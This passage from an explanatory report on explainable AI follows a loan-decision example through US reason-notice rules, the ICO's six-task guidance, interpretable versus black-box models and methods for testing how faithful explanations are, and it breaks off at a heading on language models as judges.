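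The commentary suggests how to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. These comparisons are easy with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The bank's tree has no such points, but Shapley values can supply them because they also measure an applicant against the average. In the loan example, they would rank income first and debt second.

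Scores that would mislead an applicant under the European test could therefore still be suitable for preparing an American notice. The lender uses them to select and rank the reasons but doesn't print the numbers, so nobody can add them up wrongly. But the applicant is given only reasons such as "insufficient income; excessive obligations", and doesn't learn that fixing either problem would have been enough.

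The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest box on the agency's sample form is not enough if the box doesn't reflect the real reason. The agency has since scaled back much of its guidance and enforcement, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation rather than the circulars. The changes to Regulation B that the agency proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not this duty.

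## How is an explainable system built, step by step?

A bank that knows its legal duties still has to build a loan model and explain its decisions in a letter that applicants can use. The most complete public instructions for this are in the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The regulator wrote them with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, and published them in 2020. *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes them as good practice, not as a statutory code.

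The part for technical teams consists of six tasks, which the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* gives in this order:

1. Choose which explanations to prioritise, given the sector, the use and the impact on people.
2. Collect and prepare the data with explanations in mind.
3. Build the system so that the team can extract the information that the explanations need.
4. Translate the model's reasons into language that people easily understand.
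5. Prepare the staff who will use the system.
6. Decide how to build and present the explanation.

Teams may repeat tasks or work on several at once. *XAIR*, a review of earlier reviews of XAI, instead follows the usual stages of software development: requirements analysis, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment. It has no separate stage for staff training or data, but it has one for evaluation, which a team following the ICO would benefit from adding. Neither scheme has a separate stage for monitoring a system in use.

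The guidance is under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law it refers to. The ICO's *Documentation* page, for example, still describes the old Article 22. The ICO's *Technology* page lists guidance in preparation, including new guidance on automated decisions but no replacement for this one. Since 12 May 2026, the ICO has also been legally required to write the statutory code on AI. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that the code won't take effect until 2027. Most of the six tasks are practical advice that doesn't depend on the amended articles, so a team can still use them if it checks the legal references.

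### Who needs an explanation, and for what?

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation.

| Type | What it covers | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | "You earn less than £30,000 and owe more than £10,000." |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | How to reach the review team |
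| Data | The data behind the decision and the model | The income and debt figures used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | Steps taken against bias, and whether the person got equal treatment | How the bank treated similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often the model is wrong |
| Impact | How the organisation considered effects on people and society | What the bank did to limit harm from wrong refusals |

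Each type of explanation can concern the process or the outcome. A process-based fairness explanation describes how the bank looked for bias while building the model, and an outcome-based one compares this applicant with similar people.

Only the rationale explanation depends heavily on methods such as SHAP. The others come mostly from the bank's records and statistics, and they can matter more. If the bank used an outdated debt figure, for example, the applicant needs to see that figure, and even a perfectly faithful account of how the model processed it would not help much.

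The ICO's *Task 1* recommends giving priority to rationale and responsibility explanations in almost every case, then choosing the others according to the sector and the possible harm. A hiring tool needs a fairness explanation because its training data may reflect past discrimination. A tool that looks for cancer in scans needs a safety and performance explanation because it may fail on unfamiliar images. For the loan model, fairness seems the natural third priority, since incomes and debts also reflect social differences. The team should make these choices before it designs or buys the system.

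The emphasis on context comes from the ICO's *Project ExplAIn* (2019), which reported research with the public and industry. Its citizens' juries wanted explanations most in recruitment and criminal justice, but cared more about accuracy in medical uses such as diagnosing a stroke.

### From questions to requirements

"Applicants need a rationale" is too vague a requirement for an engineer to build from. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) offers a more precise bank of questions that users might ask about an AI system, grouped into nine categories. The table gives an invented question for each category and some of the methods that the paper matches to it.

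| Category | Question in the loan example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the bank train the model on? | A description of the data |
| Output | What does 0.20 mean? | A description of the output |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Test results |
| How | How does the model decide in general? | Rules, a tree, global feature importance |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | Local feature importance |
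| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? | A counterfactual |
| What if | What if I repaid £3,000? | The output recalculated with the new debt |
| How to be that | What would get me the loan? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before I lost my approval? | A local rule |

Some of these questions sound alike but need different answers. If the applicant repaid £3,000, they would still owe £12,000 and still be refused, so the answer to "what if" may be that the decision stays the same. The last question comes from someone who was approved. With an income of £36,000, that person could earn £6,000 less and still get the loan, whatever their debt.

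Liao and colleagues started from existing methods and worked out which questions each could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers at IBM about real products and added the questions that came up. The resulting list is good for prompting discussion but incomplete, because the designers all worked for one company and were reporting what users wanted. An applicant might also ask whether the bank is allowed to use a certain fact, a question no algorithm can answer.

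The team should therefore collect questions from its own users. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes how. Designers gather users' questions, sort them, work with the engineers to match them to methods, and later evaluate the design against the same questions. In earlier interviews, designers had told Liao and colleagues that poor communication often kept data scientists from supporting explanation features, especially under pressure to release a first version quickly. Designers and data scientists can discuss a question such as "What would get me the loan?" without learning each other's vocabulary. The evidence that the process works is thin, since the paper demonstrates it on one product, a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

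Each question can then become a checkable requirement. For "how to be that", the bank might require every refusal letter to name a change in income or debt that would reverse the decision. For "why", it might require every fact in the letter to have been an input to the model, which would exclude the missed payment.

### What should the team do with the data?

Choices about data limit every later explanation. If the bank reduces an applicant's history to "customer segment 14" and gives only that to the model, even a faithful explanation can refer only to the applicant's segment. The ICO advises teams to document how they kept the inputs understandable, relevant and reasonable.

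It is stricter about unconventional data, such as a phone's location or battery readings. If a credit model uses location data, the bank should record what the data are supposed to indicate about the person and why that is a reasonable factor in the decision. If the bank can't explain this, it has a reason to drop the feature.

Counterfactual explanations can guide people's actions only if the model uses features those people can change. A lending model that used only age and past defaults could be easy to read, but its explanations would not show a rejected applicant what to do differently.

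### Should the model itself be readable?

The ICO's *Task 3* notes that strict standards for justifying credit and loan decisions largely require fully transparent models. More generally, it advises teams to prefer interpretable models for data about people's behaviour or social circumstances. Black-box models may suit biological or physical data, or tasks such as recognising speech. Before choosing one, a team should consider the risks and make sure it has suitable tools to explain the model.

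The ICO lists eleven techniques as broadly interpretable, including decision trees, linear regression and generalised additive models. It classes neural networks and random forests as black boxes. These lists are only a rough guide because, as the ICO points out, a tree with thousands of branches is hard to follow.

Rudin goes further and rejects black-box models with added explanations for all high-stakes decisions, partly because of errors in the input data. A typing error in one of COMPAS's more than 130 factors can affect whether someone gets parole, and the prisoner may never find it. Such an error is easy to see when the model is a list of three rules. Readable models also make it easier for a judge or clerk to consider facts that the model lacks.

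Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that at least one of them is probably readable. This is plausible for noisy data about people, but it doesn't guarantee an equally accurate readable model for any particular dataset, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

A well-known medical example supports Rudin. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with an additive model that also included pairs of features. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest. Its curves also showed a dangerous pattern in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals treated them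 more intensively. A doctor could see and remove this effect in the additive model, while the random forest could have learned it without anyone noticing.

In the most thorough recent comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. They trained models 68,500 times to give each type a fair chance, and they also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This is strong evidence that a loan model, which also uses tabular data, need not sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable.

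Black boxes have improved too. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, trained a transformer called TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN in 2.8 seconds beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. Hollmann and colleagues rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0, which can make a small difference in accuracy look large. Still, the result weakens any general claim that black boxes have no advantage on tables.

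Making a model readable can reduce its accuracy, and this is easier to see with images. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues compared an ordinary network with concept bottleneck models. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of bird photos. The bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% when they trained its concept and decision stages together and 24% when they trained them separately. On knee X-rays, however, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

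Interpretable models are often less accurate than black boxes on images, but often not on tabular data. A bank can find out which is true of its own data by training both kinds of model. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision should also report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. The ICO found that some banks and insurers already make this comparison, training black-box "challenger" models to benchmark the interpretable models they use with customers.

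If the black box is one percentage point more accurate, it makes 100 fewer wrong decisions in 10,000 applications. The bank's managers and engineers should decide together whether that gain is worth less certain explanations for everyone. They should also check that people understand the supposedly readable model. In a 2022 study of two public policy problems, Andrew Bell and colleagues found that people understood some black boxes, when given explanations, just as well as they understood the interpretable models.

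### Which explanation method?

A team with a readable model can take most of its explanations from the model itself. For a black box, the ICO makes fidelity the main goal and advises teams to combine several tools. Together, the tools should show how the model works, which features and interactions matter, and what a person would have to change to get a different result. Teams should also tell staff and applicants that the tools give an incomplete picture.

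The team can compare candidate methods using the fact sheets that Sokol and Flach (2019) propose in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, which describe a method along five dimensions, each with several items. Here is a shortened, invented sheet for software that searches for counterfactuals on the bank's model.

| Dimension | Examples of items | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Type of problem, compatible models, scope, computing time | Classification; any model; one decision; 2,000 queries per letter |
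| Operational | Audience, medium, interaction | Applicants without training; text; no follow-up questions |
| Usability | Fidelity, actionability, brevity | Changes only income or debt; at most two options |
| Safety | Robustness, leaks of information | Many requests could reveal the exact cut-offs |
| Validation | User studies, synthetic tests | Developers have tested it on artificial data, not with applicants |

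The last two rows are the most valuable because people who promote a method have little reason to publicise the information in them. Sokol and Flach also ask whether each entry describes the algorithm in theory or a particular implementation. For example, Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, but a software package might return only one.

Another item is whether an explanation is causal or merely actionable. It may be true that an income of £30,000 would have led to approval, but this doesn't show that earning more makes a person more likely to repay. The bank should make only the first claim in its letter.

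Developers of a new method can fill in the same sheet while they work, using it as a list of properties to aim for. Its main limitation for the bank is that it describes a method in general, so the team still has to measure how faithful the method is to this loan model.

### How should the bank present it?

The fourth task is to put the model's reasons into ordinary language, which can introduce errors even if the method was accurate. For example, "Your income counted most, followed by your debt" correctly translates the two SHAP scores, but it would mislead applicants about the debt just as the scores do. Whoever writes the standard sentences for the letters should therefore check with the engineers what each sentence implies.

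The fifth task is to train the clerks. The ICO wants them to learn the basics of machine learning and its limits, and to treat the system as an aid to their own judgement. If no person is involved in a decision, the system must give an understandable explanation by itself.

The ICO's *Task 6* recommends presenting explanations in layers. The bank's letter could begin with the reason for the refusal, the two changes that would have reversed it and the contact details of the review team. A link could lead to the data used, the model's error rate and the checks for bias. Layering avoids giving readers too much information at once, but the bank must not use the second layer to hide something most applicants would want to know.

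The regulator also wants people to be able to discuss the decision with a competent human, and to get some explanations before any decision is made. Loans are well suited to advance explanations because a lender can often simulate the result. An applicant who learns the two limits early can repay £5,000 first and avoid a refusal.

An online demonstration by Open Provenance shows that an answer can provide some kinds of explanation and omit others. An applicant who has been refused a loan clicks on a question about automation and reads that a credit officer reviewed the computer's recommendation. The answer lists what the officer relied on, including the application, a credit reference and a credit score. In the regulator's terms, this explains responsibility and data well, but an applicant who wanted to know why the score was too low would also need a rationale explanation.

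### What should the bank record and monitor?

The ICO suggests documenting every stage, from the decision to use AI at all to the way staff deliver explanations. The records should include the alternatives the team rejected, error rates for different groups and the reasons for choosing a black box. The appropriate level of detail depends on the stakes, so a system that recommends groceries needs less than one used in recruitment. A bank that buys its model is still responsible for the decisions and, according to the ICO's *Policies and procedures*, must make sure the vendor has taken the necessary steps.

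The team should also track every version of the model. For the bank, this means storing the version, the inputs, the output and the letter for each application.

The regulator asks for a schedule for monitoring and updating the model, but pays less attention to whether old explanations remain true. ISO/IEC's life-cycle clause briefly covers re-evaluation and retirement. After each monthly retraining, the bank could take recent refusal letters, apply their suggested changes to the original applications, and check what share the retrained model would approve. A sharp drop in that share would show that applicants were working towards outdated targets.

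In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) argue that XAI research largely neglects the life cycle. Teams run one method for one question, discard the result, and later run another that may contradict it. Müller and colleagues instead propose a permanent record built around a readable surrogate model. The surrogate must agree with the black box on every case observed so far, and the team must revise it whenever a new case contradicts it. LIME's formula for the loan applicant would fail this test on the first person with a low income and a low debt.

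The rule is strict, but a surrogate that fits all past cases can still be wrong about the next one. Müller and colleagues don't claim that the surrogate reveals the model's real reasoning. They assume that the black box never changes, so a bank that retrains its model every month would presumably need a new record each time. They have demonstrated the idea on one neural network with tabular data.

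### How does medicine set its own rules?

General guidance leaves much to each sector, and medicine has gone furthest in writing its own. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers about models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. It has no item devoted to explanation methods. Under the checklist, researchers should give enough detail about the full model, such as its formula or code, for others to make predictions for new patients and test it independently. They should also state how much expertise users need, but they could do both for a neural network that nobody understands.

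FUTURE-AI, published in 2025 by Karim Lekadir and colleagues, covers the whole life of a medical AI tool. A group of 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on six principles, one of which is explainability, and 30 recommendations. Two of the recommendations concern explanations directly. Developers should work out with users whether the tool needs explanations and, if so, what kind. They should then evaluate the explanations with users, including whether they are correct and how they affect people's decisions.

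The 2026 recommendations for computational pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, are more specific. They match methods, tests and conditions of use to five clinical questions, much as the question bank matches methods to users' questions. They also distinguish causal validity from causability. An explanation has causal validity if the highlighted tissue influences the model, which one can test by covering the tissue and checking whether the output changes. It has causability if it helps the pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. A heatmap that highlights the edge of the slide may accurately describe a bad model, in which case it has high causal validity but low causability.

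The review lists practical difficulties that general guidance would hardly mention. Gradient-based heatmaps can vary with the scanner and the tissue stain. Covering a region with a solid colour puts something other than tissue in the image, so the model may react to the colour rather than to the missing region. The review also recommends that pathologists be able to override the model, record their disagreement and trigger a review.

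Medical experts disagree about whether explanations should be compulsory. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) convened 37 experts to agree on requirements for AI tools that predict, for example, how a cancer will respond to treatment. They classed good performance and the ability to work on new patients as essential, but explainability only as recommended. The pathology review argues that explainability is not always necessary but contributes a lot to trust, especially during early adoption and in high-stakes decisions.

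ESMO's position is reasonable where a clinical trial can show that a tool improves patients' health, since doctors also prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. The position doesn't apply well to loans, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a good average result doesn't help someone who was refused because of a wrong debt figure.

### Where do these sources agree?

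The guides that cover design start with the people who need an explanation, and none offers one method for everyone. The ICO, FUTURE-AI and the pathology review all adjust their demands to each use and its risks. When the stakes are higher, however, Rudin insists on a readable model, while the ESMO panel puts proof of performance first.

Teams set most of the difficult thresholds themselves. Nobody specifies how much accuracy a bank should give up for a readable model, or how closely a surrogate must match a black box. The ICO concedes that choosing which explanations to prioritise "is not an exact science". It asks teams to show through testing that their tools are informative and not misleading, but it sets no pass mark. A bank could therefore work through all six tasks in good faith and still send applicants the two SHAP scores.

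## How should an explanation be tested?

The bank has to test its explanations to catch a misleading letter before it goes out, but there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. The bank can check a prediction against what borrowers later repay, but an explanation describes how the model reached the prediction. People need the explanation because they can't read this directly from a neural network.

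Looking at an explanation is not enough to test it. Suppose a heatmap for a photo of a dog highlights the grass. Either the explanation method has failed, or it has correctly shown that the classifier relies on grass. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) that a sensible-looking heatmap is just as ambiguous, because a faulty method can produce one for a faulty model. People who trust explanations that look right will sometimes trust a bad model.

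Researchers can test an explanation method by comparing its explanations with a known answer. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications that propose such tests, more than for any other type of test. Some researchers create artificial data or a simple model, such as a decision tree, and check whether the method recovers the reasons they built in. Others ask people to mark the parts of a picture or text that matter. But these markings show what people would have relied on, which may differ from what the model relied on. In photographs, a method that always highlights the centre can also score well, because the subject is usually there.

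### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluation into levels, and most later work, including Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy, uses this division. At the most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, experts do a real task. The bank could give explanations to half its clerks and count how many of the model's mistakes each half catches. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when given explanations written by other people.

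Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The last task suits loan letters, and people given a letter with only the two SHAP scores probably couldn't do it.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a substitute for an explanation's quality, such as the number of rules in a list, without testing the explanation on people. This requires few resources and is easy to repeat, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model or the measure. They did not settle which substitutes suit which real tasks. Since few papers include user studies, much of the field has adopted the substitutes without that validation.

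### Deleting features

The most common automatic test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how the output changes. If the model relied on those features, its score for the decision should fall quickly. For the refused applicant, the estimated probability of approval should rise quickly.

The tester ranks the features by the size of their scores, then removes them one at a time, rerunning the model after each removal. In the loan example, removing a feature can mean averaging the model's output over the values that feature takes among all applicants, as the Shapley calculation did.

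| Ranking | Nothing removed | First fact removed | Both removed | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Debt first | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The ranking with debt first does worse, as expected under this definition of removal. SHAP and LIME both rank income first, so they tie for the best result. The test uses only the order of the features, so it can't detect that the scores obscure how income and debt interact.

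Infidelity, a measure that Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also takes the sizes of the scores into account. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give it as

INFD = E[ (φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Here x is the input, I is a change subtracted from it, s is the model's score and φ is the list of attributions. The product φᵀI is the change in score the attributions predict, and the bracket after it is the actual change. The measure averages the squared error over many changes, so lower values are better.

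For the loan applicant, the possible changes are withholding the income, the debt or both. SHAP predicts rises of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, and LIME predicts 0.35, 0.25 and 0.60. The actual rises are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. If the three changes count equally, LIME is slightly more faithful, with an average squared error of 0.005 against about 0.007 for SHAP. But SHAP is exactly right when both facts are withheld, and if that case makes up half of the test, SHAP has the lower error, 0.005 against about 0.006. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on how the tester weights the changes, even though the model and the explanations stay the same.

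### Why deletion can mislead

A model needs some value in every field, so "removing" a feature normally means replacing its value. The choice of replacement can determine the result. The table shows the tree's output after three kinds of removal.

| Replacement | Income removed | Debt removed | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all applicants | 0.60 | 0.50 | Income first |
| Zero | 0.20 | 0.80 | Debt first |
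| The cut-offs, £30,000 and £10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Tie |

Setting the income to zero has no effect because zero is also below £30,000. A tester who used zeros, a common choice, would conclude that only debt mattered.

Replacement can also create inputs unlike any the model was trained on. The tree still gives a sensible output for an applicant with no income, but a neural network trained without such applicants might return almost anything. The pathology review warned that covering parts of an image with patches causes the same problem. A method could get a good result by choosing regions whose removal makes the image look strange.

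Correlated features cause the opposite error. Suppose the model also received the applicant's job title. If a tester removed the income, the model might still infer it from the job title, and the output would hardly change. The income would look unimportant even though the model had used it.

### Retraining, randomising and repeating

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy for unnatural inputs in 2019, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the features that a method ranks highest from all the data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures the loss of accuracy:

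loss = accuracy with all features − accuracy after removal and retraining

A large loss of accuracy indicates that the method found informative features. The new model was trained on inputs with the gaps, so they no longer disrupt its predictions. But it is a different model, and may have learned to use the job title where the old one used income. The test is therefore better evidence of which information is in the data than of what the original model did. It also takes a lot of computation, and a bank that bought a secret model can't retrain it.

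A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, made the explanations again and compared them with the originals. If a photo's saliency map looks much the same before and after, it can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines and has no training. People are easily fooled by such maps because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". A related test trains the model on shuffled labels instead of randomising its weights.

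Failing a randomisation test is strong evidence against a method, but passing one is only weak evidence in its favour. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because different weights would give different noise.

Stability tests make small changes to the input and check how much the explanation changes. One version, from David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, is

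L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the explanation for input x, and the maximum runs over inputs x′ close to x. A lower value means a more stable explanation. This makes sense for heatmaps, since an invisible change to a photo that leaves the output alone should not move the highlighted region from the dog to the sky.

A faithful explanation has to change when the model's output does. For an applicant who earns £29,999 and owes £15,000, one more pound of income raises the tree's output from 0.20 to 0.80 and the Shapley value for income from −0.30 to +0.15. A stability test would penalise SHAP for this correct result. A method that gave every applicant the same two scores would be perfectly stable but usually wrong. Stability is therefore a poor substitute for faithfulness, though testing it can expose methods whose results vary for no good reason.

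### Twelve properties, 41 groups of metrics

Each test covers only part of what people want from an explanation, so several groups have tried to list all the parts. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected 606 papers published at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, one in three evaluated it only with anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing and that the authors might have picked for that reason. Nauta and colleagues propose checking twelve properties, whose names all begin with "Co".

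| Group | Property | What it means for the bank's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The reasons match what the model did |
| | Completeness | They cover enough of the model's behaviour |
| | Consistency | The same case always gets the same reasons |
| | Continuity | Similar applicants get similar reasons |
| | Contrastivity | The reasons for a refusal differ from those for an approval |
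| | Covariate complexity | The letter uses facts people understand, such as income |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format and order are clear |
| | Confidence | It indicates how certain the model is |
| User | Context | It suits the applicant's needs |
| | Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe |
| | Controllability | The applicant can explore or influence the explanation |

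The list makes it harder to confuse correctness with coherence. The missed-payment explanation from the introduction is coherent, because people expect banks to care about missed payments, but it is not correct. If the model relied on something absurd, a correct letter would be incoherent, and the bank would need to know what the model had relied on.

Dembinsky and colleagues developed VXAI, a framework that covers only tests that need no human participants. They looked at 1,459 publications, kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and merged the metrics into 41 groups. They classify each group by the property it measures, the type of explanation it suits and how far the tester has to intervene. The seven properties are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. The five types of explanation are feature attributions, concepts, examples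 (which include counterfactuals), readable surrogate models and explanations in natural language.

The level of intervention is the most practical of the three classifications, because it tells testers what access they need:

- the explanation alone, for example to count the facts in a letter;
- the model's outputs, to compare them with a surrogate's;
- altered inputs, as in deletion and stability tests;
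- an altered model, as in retraining and randomisation;
- a special set-up in which the right answer is known.

Fidelity (faithfulness) has the most metrics. Of the 41 groups, 18 measure it directly and three measure it partly. Dembinsky and colleagues take this as a sign that fidelity is important and that there is no accepted way to measure it. Only two of the groups had been used on natural-language explanations, the kind that language models produce, though the researchers think 15 more could be adapted.

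VXAI is a good catalogue of metrics, but a bank can't use it to decide whether its letters are good enough. Few of the metrics come with a threshold, and Dembinsky and colleagues did not run them to see which ones agree. They advise testers to use several complementary metrics and to compare each result with that of a random explanation. They also warn about methods that already optimise the quantity being measured. Software that searches for the closest counterfactual will do well on a test of closeness, whether or not applicants can make the change it suggests.

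### Software and documentation

Quantus, a software package by Anna Hedström and colleagues, implements many of these tests. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, it has 27 metrics for feature attributions in six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic tests, which check mathematical conditions. Shared code lets two teams measure the same thing, provided they run the same function with the same settings. They still have to choose those settings, including the replacement values that reversed the result in the loan example.

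Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys and found that researchers often use one name for different metrics or different names for the same property. The paper proposes documenting every new metric on a one-page XAI Evaluation Card. The card is similar to Sokol and Flach's fact sheets, which describe explanation methods rather than the metrics used to test them.

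| Section | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name; property it targets; level of evaluation, following Doshi-Velez and Kim |
| Scope and context | Type of model and data, local or global; assumptions |
| Implementation and validation | Available code; evidence that the metric works; gaming risk; known failures |
| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics; what to do when they disagree; when not to use the metric |

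The most original field on the card is gaming risk, where authors must describe how a method could score well without giving better explanations. They have little reason to volunteer this information. Gipiškis and Kurasova's sample card for the deletion test lists its dependence on the replacement value and its problems with unnatural inputs and correlated features. They say that nobody should use the test by itself.

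Their sample also shows that the template lacks a field for whether high or low scores are better. The deletion test they describe measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence, and a smaller area normally indicates a better explanation. The card nevertheless presents a high score as good, so a reader who took it literally would rank methods backwards. This is easy to fix, but the card has bigger limits. Gipiškis and Kurasova concede that it does not settle which properties explanations should have, and it will only help if journals and conferences get authors to fill it in.

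### Explanation methods disagree

Explanations need testing partly because different methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often seen methods contradict each other about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against. The often-quoted figure of 84% comes from these interviews. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) attributes it to "a large practitioner study", which overstates the size of a study with 25 interviews.

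The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign, but not about the exact scores. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top features in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP scored large patches and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Two gradient-based methods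 that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Feature agreement on the COMPAS data looked better, but the data have only seven features and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three, so the measure can't fall below 0.6.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

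Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that their disagreement is informative only when both methods explain the same output and treat missing features in the same way. A saliency map measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, while SHAP measures the effect of not knowing a feature, so they need not match. The paper recommends checking for such differences before drawing any conclusion from a disagreement.

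*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods mainly to how they divide the joint effect of interacting features and how they handle correlated ones. Income and debt are unrelated in the loan example, so the gap between SHAP and LIME comes entirely from the interaction. Together, the two facts lower the output by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP gives each fact half of this joint effect, or 0.10. LIME's weights give each fact 0.15, and a higher starting value offsets the excess.

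GRANITE addresses this by splitting the data into regions where joint effects are small and explaining each region separately. Among low-income applicants, the bank's tree depends only on debt, so there is no joint effect left to divide. This works well for a tree with two questions, but a complex model may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

### So do the tests

Choosing the method with the best faithfulness score does not reliably settle these disputes, because the scores conflict too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for common-sense questions. The metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average (36% to 54% for individual models), close to the 50% expected if each result were decided by a coin toss.

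Shanklin and colleagues think this happens because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of important features could mean either that the decision depended on those features or that they were enough to produce it. Which reading a test uses depends on which altered inputs it compares, what response counts in the explanation's favour and how it combines the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing tests in this form to show where these choices differ.

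In their example, a credit model adds 4 points of risk when an applicant has both a short credit history and heavy use of credit, but none for either alone. It adds 3 points for late payments and 2.5 for frequent credit checks. An applicant with all four problems has 9.5 extra points, and the lender must name two reasons. Which two it should name depends on the reading.

| Reasons named | Points removed if both are fixed | Points left if only these remain |
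|---|---|---|
| Late payments and credit checks | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Heavy credit use and late payments | 7 | 3 |

Two tests from a 2020 paper are meant to measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness removes the named features and checks how far the model's score falls, so it favours the second pair. Sufficiency keeps only the named features and checks how much of the score remains, so it favours the first pair.

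Using Shapley values also gives late payments and credit checks as the reasons, because the 4 points are split into 2 and 2. A procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo picks the reasons for refusal notices in roughly this way. Shanklin and colleagues object that an applicant whose heavy credit use was a recording error would not be prompted to check it, although correcting that entry would remove 4 points. They don't offer a simple replacement. If a penalty applied when either of two problems was present, fixing only one would change nothing, so a rule based on single changes would identify neither problem.

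A refusal notice should show where an application fell short, so the applicant should be compared with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows this, but their own illustration used a much stronger applicant. The purpose of an explanation can settle some of the choices in a test and leave others open.

### Language models as judges

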